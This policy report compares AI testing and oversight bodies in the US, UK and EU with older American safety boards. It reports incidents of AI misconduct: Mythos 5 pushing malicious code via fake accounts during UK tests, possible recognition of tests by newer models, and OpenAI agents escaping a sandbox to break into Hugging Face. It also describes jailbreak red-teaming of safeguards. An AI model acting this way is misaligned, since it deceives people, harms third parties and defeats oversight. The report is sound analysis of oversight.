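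Obernolte's bill authorizes $20 million a year, which he called "insufficient". He proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. A House rule limits how much new money a bill can authorize for an agency, and Transformer reported that the limit here was $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more funding and promised to work on it before a vote by the full House. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

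The Great American AI Act is more ambitious and further from passing. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and by July they had released only a discussion draft. It would override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought that part was too broad. Its sponsors have been trying to pass pieces of it separately.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
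|---|---|---|
| Existence | Makes the center permanent in law | Does the same |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million |
| Home | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Powers | Much as now | Licenses and oversees private auditors of AI models |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Frontier companies must have a licensed auditor |
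| What companies must do with findings | Nothing new | Have an auditor, but not follow its recommendations |

The third and oldest proposal is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced with two colleagues in April 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July. The bill would have established the institute in law, within NIST and under its original name, and left testing dependent on companies' cooperation. That version expired in January 2025 without a vote by the full Senate.

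The November 2026 elections left little time for any of this. The committee vote in June is the latest recorded step for Obernolte's smaller bill. Any bill that the House and Senate haven't both passed by early January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The unanimous vote is a good sign for a second attempt, though the committee also approved most of that day's other AI bills unanimously.

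Roll Call and Transformer don't mention any rule on publishing findings or dismissing the director in either of Obernolte's bills. The center's troubles in 2026 mostly involved these two matters. If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been law that April, the White House could apparently still have removed Burns, the Commerce Department could still have taken down its page about the agreements, and Cairncross could still have paused the reports. The act would have helped more in early 2025, when the danger was that the administration would cut the institute to nothing. A statute would also help with hiring, because good researchers are more likely to join an office they expect to exist in two years.

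Some lawmakers want to move the center out of the Commerce Department and have considered the departments of Energy, War and State. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing products for danger. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but it has resisted outside reviewers for years, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's experience shows. Moving the center also would not protect it from White House interference, since the president controls all four departments.

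The Great American AI Act would change the center's position most, because it would require companies to use auditors licensed by CAISI. Licensing is a binding power, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably couldn't protect the person who issues the licenses from dismissal. A president could then influence which auditors judge the models, and a company with friends in the White House would have a reason to ask the president to do so.

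Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may change until "some scary thing happens", after which Congress might want to strengthen CAISI quickly. Lawmakers acted on automatic train braking in the same way, after an accident, and the transport board's long record gave them a ready remedy. CAISI has built a similar record on Chinese models. If the incident involves an American model, lawmakers will have far less of the center's work to draw on.

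## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute has several times CAISI's budget but no legal power over companies. The EU's AI Office can make OpenAI or Google hand over documents, and since August 2026 companies that refuse have faced fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Both belong to larger political organizations that can redirect them.

### A unit that ministers can move

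The British institute is a unit inside a government department, not a separate legal entity. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers answer for its work in Parliament. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On July 22, in his first week as prime minister, Andy Burnham broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). He didn't need a vote in Parliament to do this. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that the wider reshuffle of technology policy divided experts. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed the old department.

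The move brought the testers closer to the prime minister, but it also put them alongside teams whose job is to promote the use of AI. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the effort to get civil servants to use AI. A new AI Taskforce near the prime minister's office is supposed to find ways for AI to raise growth. CAISI is in a similar position inside the Commerce Department.

Peter Kyle, an earlier technology secretary, had already narrowed the institute's remit. When he announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse, and would not work on bias or free speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute went on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so its daily work changed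 less than the new name suggested.

Within a year and a half, ministers renamed the institute, narrowed its mission and moved it, all without legislation. But it has survived two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party, from the Conservatives, who founded it, to Labour, who let it grow. A new minister is probably more likely to change its agenda than to close it.

Its leaders change quickly too. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that he was only a few months into the job. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, and by November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. None of them had a fixed term or protection from removal. CAISI also lost two directors in 2026, but the British changes seem to have caused much less disruption.

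### Money and pay

While recruiting in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put its funding at about £66 million a year. Press comparisons with CAISI imply a similar figure of $80 million to $90 million. Stan noted that Bloomberg has described the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

The AI Security Institute uses its money to hire people who could earn more elsewhere. It has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertises a "unique structure" that lets it work like a startup inside the government, which in practice has meant special pay. Job advertisements in 2024 and 2025 offered researchers and engineers roughly £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a normal civil service salary and an allowance for technical skills. The top of that range is high for a British official but still low by the standards of AI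 companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit the institute with bringing strong technical people into government.

Some of those people will presumably go back to the companies. The institute has no statute of its own on conflicts of interest, so it has to rely on the ordinary rules for civil servants.

The UK institute's budget is about six times the Chemical Safety Board's, and the institute doesn't need to investigate on site. But it has to pay to repeat its tests on each new model, and developers replace their models every few months, whereas a chemical plant stays much the same for years.

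### A test that OpenAI acted on

The institute tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026), a New York Times profile, describes a safeguard test in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to their own algorithm.

OpenAI has published an account of one such project. In May 2025 the institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The tests covered ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and later GPT-5. According to OpenAI, which described the work that September, the company gave the testers much more than a customer gets:

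- early versions of the safeguards;
- versions of the models that would answer harmful questions, so that testers could see what the safeguards were holding back;
- the internal rules on what the safeguards should block;
- the written reasoning of the monitoring model that checks conversations.

The testers looked for jailbreaks, especially universal ones, which work on many harmful questions with little adjustment. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and tested again after the company made repairs. OpenAI said that some of the reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, the smaller models that detect forbidden content.

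This is direct evidence of influence, since the company itself connected its changes to the findings. But it comes only from OpenAI, which didn't publish the reports or say how many weaknesses remained. Anthropic said that month that a universal jailbreak found by American and British government testers had similarly led it to redesign part of its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release.

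A small body without powers got these results because the companies wanted them. Jailbreaks are embarrassing and usually cheap to fix, so a developer benefits when an outside team finds one first. The companies described making repairs but did not describe delaying releases. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would cost a company far more, and no public example shows how any of them would respond to one.

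### The disagreement over Mythos 5

During a later evaluation by the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The rate reported in Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) is about one test in five.

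Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about why. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have become better at recognizing tests, in which case the good results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Because a company has a commercial interest in the first explanation, readers benefit from a second opinion from people who don't sell the model.

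In this episode, a model under evaluation reached a person outside the experiment who had not agreed to take part. AI testers can create new risks through their work, whereas the older boards rarely do because they mostly examine accidents after they happen. If the institute's safeguards fail, it answers to the Cabinet Office and, through ministers, to Parliament, but no law specifies what it must report.

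### Tests that came late or not at all

Nobody can say how often developers have refused the institute access, because they don't have to disclose refusals. The known cases show that access was uneven from the beginning. In April 2024, half a year after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the big American labs had not yet given the institute a model before release. When the British and American institutes tested two models late that year, they warned that they had limited time and resources. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and gave it to the institute only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promises on safety.

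Anthropic had been among the more cooperative companies. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 9, 2026, that Anthropic had decided to leave the institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. The decision was the first of its kind. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would apparently not get access to those models either.

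The instruction came from the US Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also been named in the pause on CAISI's reports. An official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but it makes Britain's access to the most dangerous models depend on how quickly American agencies finish that work.

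The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption counts from September 24, when the White House's request was first reported, to October 11, when its reversal was reported. But the institute had missed Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks before September 24, so its access to Anthropic's new models was broken for at least a month. The reversal couldn't restore the pre-release testing the institute had missed, because that testing can't be done after a model is released. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the change as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on October 12 that the institute was testing the latest models again, following work with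 the developers and the US government.

In September the pressure came from Washington, whereas critics usually worry that a company will change its policy and shut the institute out. Even a British law would not have settled an argument with the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access and support British firms that check AI systems, for example by helping the government decide what such firms must be able to do. They also suggest research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a developer's claims about how it built or tested a model. Supporting the British firms would require a wider mandate, which would take a political decision.

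### Close to the prime minister

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was stepping back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

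Narayan thanked her and praised her for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centers. She had therefore helped both to judge how dangerous AI models were and to attract the industry that makes them. Nothing suggests that this changed a test result, but the NWTRB's statute would not have allowed an equivalent arrangement because it excludes employees of the department under review.

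The benefits of being close to power showed in November. On November 29, the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. The next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. His office published it, and so did the institute, as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems.

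Burnham gave the committee four principles that he wants to take into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Humans must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, Burnham says that his intervention had come from the institute, among others, and credits Sunak with founding it.

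There is no recent record of a head of government reading out a warning from any of the American boards and changing his public position the next day. It is harder to tell how much the letter itself influenced Burnham. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he said that he had taken considerable advice before speaking and had talked with the labs, including Anthropic, and with other leaders. The letter arrived on a Sunday, the day before his prepared statement, and may well have been written to support it. The institute's advice could still have shaped the statement in private meetings in the weeks before.

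The same closeness makes the institute dependent on the prime minister's goodwill. The directors' warning became public because the prime minister welcomed it, and no law would require a future prime minister who disliked such a letter to publish or answer it. By contrast, the Secretary of Energy must explain in writing why he rejects a formal recommendation, even if he explains it badly. The institute has had a more receptive audience than any of those boards, but it cannot require the government to listen.

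### A cybersecurity bill

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not produced a general AI law. The closest it has come is a clause it added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19, 2026. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests. Companies that didn't comply could face sanctions.

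These powers would reach AI developers indirectly. The bill protects essential services such as energy and data centers, and if one of them relies on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose, which is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It adds that the government would follow up with secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, and would consult the industry. A British official therefore could not demand a model as soon as the clause became law.

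Smith objected that Parliament would get only one real chance to examine the clause because ministers had introduced it so late. She also argued that regulation can cause Britain to lose access to AI. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a similar argument in December. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He spoke a week after the prime minister asked for independent checks on developers, and two months after Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

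Reynolds has a point about size. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company could more easily leave it. But the 7% and 11% figures only weakly support him. Britain had no AI law and still missed 7% of releases, so a law on frontier models can't have caused those delays. The EU's stricter rules explain at most the four-point difference, and some of that may come from its data protection and competition law. In September 2026 the institute lost access for a month, and no AI law caused it.

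A legal power could also make companies less willing to cooperate with the institute's staff than they are now. OpenAI, for example, might not have volunteered its prototypes and internal documents to a regulator. Ministers could reduce that risk by giving the power to a separate regulator, but the institute would then depend on that regulator and its ministers to obtain any model a company refused to share.

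### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. All developers of such models must keep technical documents, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, though the rules are looser for open-source developers.

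The Act sets stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers), although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

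The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission alone, not to the 27 national governments, and the Commission has entrusted the work to the office. It can go through these steps:

| Step | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information (Article 91) | Demand documents, test results and other information | It must give its legal basis, purpose and a deadline |
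| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The information was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require changes (Article 93) | Tell the company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Before requiring a reduction in risk, it needs serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
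| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and can be heard first |

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For a developer with €100 million in turnover, 3% is €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. Refusing access for an evaluation is itself a reason for a fine, which is the clearest difference from Britain. Companies can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

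The EU has a weaker position than Britain on early access to models. The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, and its duties apply mainly to models that are on the European market or about to enter it. When companies cooperate, the British institute works on models weeks before their release. The EU can punish a company over a dangerous model, but it may not see the model until the public does.

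A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills part of this gap. Developers can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a risk report on each covered model by the time they release the model, and usually to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

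The dates have caused confusion because the EU changed some of them in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). General-purpose models have a separate timetable.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
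| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | Postponed duties for high-risk systems |

For a full year, then, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a body much closer to an American oversight board, a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. In 2025 the Commission sought 60 experts to serve renewable two-year terms. They may not take instructions from anyone, must be independent of AI developers, and must publish their financial and other interests.

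The panel helps the office design tests and decide which models carry systemic risk. Its most interesting power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified that way. The alert must identify the developer's contact point and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

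Once an alert arrives, the Commission may use its enforcement powers to investigate, but it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. An alert is also one of the Act's grounds for evaluating a model with systemic risk. The advisers can therefore start a process that may end in a recall or a fine, although they can't order either.

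Suppose panel members found that a new model gave unusually good help with making a pathogen. They could write an alert describing their evidence. The AI Office could then demand the developer's test results and, if it was investigating a systemic risk, test the model itself. If the results raised serious concern, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

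Each stage is discretionary. The Act itself doesn't oblige the Commission to open an investigation, and sets no deadline for explaining why it hasn't. In this respect an alert is weaker than a formal recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which the Secretary of Energy has to accept or reject. An alert is stronger in another respect, because the body that receives it can act against an unwilling private company. It also has less legal force than the triggers at the two American health panels, and that difference may make the European experts' positions a little more secure.

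The panel's weak point is that the Commission both chooses its members and receives their alerts. The president must choose NWTRB members from nominees put forward by the National Academy of Sciences, but the EU has no comparable filter. If the Commission wanted a quieter panel, it could decline to renew the most outspoken members after two years.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work. PCLOB similarly has to go through the Attorney General for a subpoena. The panel's experts have no access right of their own, so they may have to base an alert on published research, their own tests of publicly available models, or what the office shows them.

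### Whether the office can use its powers

The Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Not all of them examined frontier models, because the office also supports European AI companies, funds research and helps apply the rest of the Act. It is part of DG CNECT, the digital policy department, under a commissioner responsible for Europe's "tech sovereignty" as well as for regulating technology. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and no rules to enforce, so it probably has many more people whose main work is testing models.

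The EU AI Office first advertised for technology specialists in 2024, on contracts rather than as permanent officials. In 2025 it also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which is roughly what the British institute spends in six weeks.

The EU AI Office may lack the expertise to use its powers. It needs people who can answer a developer's specialists when they dispute an evaluation, but it doesn't have to find every danger itself. The Act puts the burden of testing on the developer, so officials can begin by asking for the company's results and looking for gaps, which takes fewer people than running the tests from scratch. The Chemical Safety Board works with 42 staff partly because companies have to give it their records.

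This approach works best when the company's tests are good enough to reveal the problem. It would work poorly in a case like Mythos 5, where the British testers and the developer got similar results but disagreed about what they meant. The Commission needs its own experts to settle that kind of disagreement, and it can appoint panel members or contractors to carry out an evaluation. Some of the best-qualified contractors will also have developers as clients.

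There is very little enforcement to judge yet. In early December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months, and it is unlikely to have fined one by then. The department that enforces the AI Act also enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. It opened its first formal case under that law in December 2023, against X, and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that speed, the first fine under the AI Act would come in 2028. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so the Commission's quicker powers to demand information and require a company to reduce a risk matter more for safety than fines.

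The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. The largest developers are American, and the US government treats European technology rules as grounds for a trade dispute. Weeks after the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. An official at the AI Office can recommend action against an American company, but the commissioners decide, and they also have to think about tariffs and defense. Some of them may keep asking for more information to put off a decision.

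## Which design features went with influence

Legal design mattered less for these bodies' influence than for whether they could keep working at all. The boards with the best records had an outside audience, such as a regulator, a court or a worried industry, that could act on their findings and had a reason to. The table compares the eight bodies as of early December 2026, using the latest staff and budget figures.

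| Body | Size | Power | Access | Freedom to publish | Who appoints | Quorum and lapses | Outside allies | Best example of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | 26 staff, $13.7 million | Advisory | Executive branch records, by law | Free, within secrecy rules | President and Senate | Three of five; no quorum for nearly 9 of 19 years | European Commission, civil liberties groups | End of bulk phone records collection, 2015 |
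| Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (NWTRB) | Up to 10 professional staff | Advisory | Department records and drafts, by law | Free | President, from the Academy's list | No rule; one member since July 2025 | Nevada, while a license was in prospect | New work on corrosive dust, 2004 |
| Chemical Safety Board | 42 staff, $14 million | Advisory; two regulators must respond | Sites, records and subpoenas, by law | Free, but a lone member can't approve accident reports | President and Senate | Three, or everyone in office if fewer; two members now | Chemical industry, steelworkers, Congress | Industry guidance on refinery trailers, 2007 |
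| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | About 110 staff, $42 million | Secretary of Energy must respond | Sites and records, by law; denials in 2026 | Free, within secrecy rules | President and Senate | Three of five; no quorum since January 2025 | New Mexico legislators | Upgrades at a tritium plant |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | About 400 staff, $140 million | Secretary of Transportation must respond | Sites and records, by law | Free | President and Senate | Three of five; kept its quorum in 2025 | Congress, press | Closure of a helicopter route, 2025 |
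| CAISI | $10 million plus a loan | Advisory | By consent, except for open-weight models | White House paused reports in 2026 | The administration | Single director; two left in 2026 | Some lawmakers in both parties | Anthropic's redesigned safeguards, 2025, with the British institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, about £66 million | Advisory | By consent | No legal guarantee | The government | No quorum; two directors share the job | Prime minister, developers | OpenAI's repaired safeguards, 2025 |
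| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff | Binding | By law, with fines since August 2026 | Commission decides | European Commission | No quorum | Too early to say | None yet |

Some examples in the last column are stronger evidence of influence than others. OpenAI itself linked its fixes to the British reports. Several factors led Congress to end the phone records program. For the tritium plant, the only evidence is that some work continued after the Department of Energy rejected the board's recommendation.

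### The quorum rule

Suppose that a board has five seats and needs three members to act. Each seat has someone in it 80 percent of the time, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance of having exactly *k* members is

C(5, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(5−*k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* seats out of five. For three, four and five members this gives 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the board has a quorum about 94 percent of the time. The next table repeats the sum for emptier boards and for other rules. "Two needed" is in effect the Chemical Safety Board's current rule for accident reports.

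| How often each seat has a member | Three of five needed | Two needed | One is enough | Single director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99% | Almost 100% | 80% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% | 99% | 60% |
| 40% | 32% | 66% | 92% | 40% |

A three-member quorum makes a board more reliable than a single director only if each seat is full more than half the time. PCLOB has had a quorum for a little over ten of its nineteen years, about as expected if each seat were full 52 percent of the time. A vacancy also disrupts a single-headed office less than these figures suggest, because an acting director can step in, as Arvind Raman did at CAISI, whereas nobody can temporarily fill an empty PCLOB seat.

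The formula assumes that seats become vacant for unrelated reasons. Mass dismissals break that assumption because one decision empties several seats. Since January 2025 President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of at least eight agencies have sued.

If a president removes the two opposition members of a five-seat board and leaves their seats empty, the other three seats must all be filled for a quorum. If each seat is filled 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a quorum falls from 94 percent to 0.8³, or 51 percent. If each is filled 60 percent of the time, it falls from 68 percent to 22 percent. After three dismissals, as at PCLOB, a quorum is impossible until someone new arrives. If all five seats fill and empty together, the board can act only as often as a single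 director's post would be filled.

Vacancies do less harm when a board's quorum is based on the number of members in office. The Chemical Safety Board has such a rule, so it could keep issuing accident reports when it fell to two members in 2025. Under PCLOB's rule, it would have had to stop.

Being able to act did not bring influence, though. The NWTRB has no quorum requirement, so its one member still writes to the Department of Energy, but the department has had little reason to answer since it stopped pursuing its license. The NTSB has the strongest record of the eight boards, even though it has the same three-member quorum rule as PCLOB.

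### Staff and money

The NTSB is also the largest and richest of the five US boards, but size and influence don't always go together. The DNFSB has about three times the Chemical Safety Board's budget, yet the Department of Energy has left many of the DNFSB's requests unanswered. The NWTRB, with at most ten professional staff, got the same department to do new analysis of a serious safety question.

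Money matters more for AI testers because computing power and repeated tests are expensive. But CAISI's assessments of Chinese models have drawn attention from Congress and Anthropic, even though its budget is a fraction of the British institute's.

Staff quality may depend on an agency's autonomy as well as on pay. *Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies, 1998–2021* argues that autonomy attracts people who care about policy and encourages them to build expertise. It also reports a dispute over whether legal insulation protects that expertise better than presidential control. The British institute gives some support to those who doubt that it does, since it has no legal insulation and still hired former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

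### Power

Binding power has produced no visible influence in these cases, but only because the EU AI Office could not use it until August 2026. The evidence on whether a duty to respond goes with influence is mixed. The Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing to the NTSB, as the Secretary of Energy must to the DNFSB, but the NTSB's recommendations lead to much more action.

Even the NTSB can urge a safety measure for years without getting it adopted. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* describes the board's requests for ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position and speed of nearby aircraft. The board urged its use after a 2019 midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, but the Federal Aviation Administration still didn't require it at the time of the 2025 collision near Washington. Board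 chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that the Washington collision would not have happened if the airliner had carried it.

Advisers without the power to give orders can still have high acceptance rates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* says that agencies had carried out 77 percent of its past recommendations, against a target of 80 percent. The figure was 70 percent a year earlier, but GAO then counted what agencies had done after four years and now allows five, so the rise may reflect only the extra year. GAO has 3,556 staff and spends 96 percent of its audit resources on work that Congress requests or requires, which helps explain why agencies act on its recommendations. Like the NTSB, GAO itself judges whether a recommendation has succeeded.

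The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a cleaner test. Its committees of outside experts vote on whether it should approve particular drugs, and the agency then decides. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) found that the agency's later actions matched 262 of 298 votes from 2010 to 2021, or 88 percent. An earlier count, BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*, reported a match for 78 percent of 376 votes from 2008 to 2015.

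The 88 percent figure combines two very different results. The FDA agreed with the committee in 142 of the 147 cases where the committee favored a new drug's first approval, but in only 40 of the 60 where it opposed approval. The negative votes are better evidence of influence, because the FDA would probably have approved most of the favored drugs anyway.

The FDA also decides when to ask for advice. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reported that the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 59 percent to 6 percent between 2011 and 2021. Over the same decade, the agency still followed most of the advice it received. An AI institute could have the same problem if developers follow its advice on the models they share but share fewer models.

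### Access

A legal right to information let PCLOB check the government's classified success stories about the phone records program, which outsiders could not do. But access and influence are only loosely linked. The DNFSB has the strongest access law of the five boards, yet in July 2026 it reported eight explicit denials of access. The British institute has no legal right of access, but OpenAI gave it prototypes and internal documents.

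Access by consent works less well after something has gone wrong. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An NTSB investigator, by contrast, doesn't need the airline to approve the questions. California's law on frontier models defines critical incidents narrowly, so it didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in.

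Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access a tester needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much access the probes had to the model's internals, how many queries they could make, and how large they were.

- **Unfair treatment of two groups.** The probe estimated the gap between a simple model's average predictions for each group. More queries and a larger probe helped more than a view inside the model.
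- **Cheating by the developer.** The probe had to spot when a developer passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. Here a view of the hidden layers, the calculations between input and output, was decisive.
- **Lies by a language model.** One hidden layer gave most of the benefit. When the probe met kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, seeing more layers didn't always help, but a larger probe did.

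The experiments covered only small models and four open language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier systems. But they suggest that an institute could sometimes accept less access to a model's internals in return for more queries and computing power. This trade is worst when the institute has reason to distrust the company, because detecting manipulation depended most on that access.

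### Freedom to publish

Advisory boards apply pressure mainly by publishing. Didion Milling responded quickly to publication, as did the Department of Energy in the NWTRB's 2003 dispute over corrosion. CAISI lost some of this leverage when the White House paused its reports.

Private reports can also have influence. OpenAI repaired its safeguards in response to reports from the British institute that neither side published. But such reports have much less influence when the fix would delay a profitable model, because nobody outside knows that the tester objected.

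Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Boeing also has trade secrets, but companies that help with an NTSB investigation have no role in the board's analysis.

### Appointment and insulation

Elaborate appointment rules didn't reliably bring influence in these cases. PCLOB has fixed terms, a party limit and Senate confirmation, but only one member. The government chooses the British institute's directors as it likes, yet the prime minister read their warning aloud to MPs.

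Political scientists have scored the statutes of 321 federal agencies and bureaus, as they stood around 2012, on two scales. The *leadership* score rises with fixed terms, party balance and other limits on who may run an agency. The *decision* score rises when an agency can, for example, bypass White House review, go to court on its own or raise its own money. The average on both scales is zero.

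| Board | Leadership score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | 2.06 | −0.48 |
| NTSB | 0.89 | 2.77 |
| DNFSB | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Chemical Safety Board | 0.24 | 1.78 |

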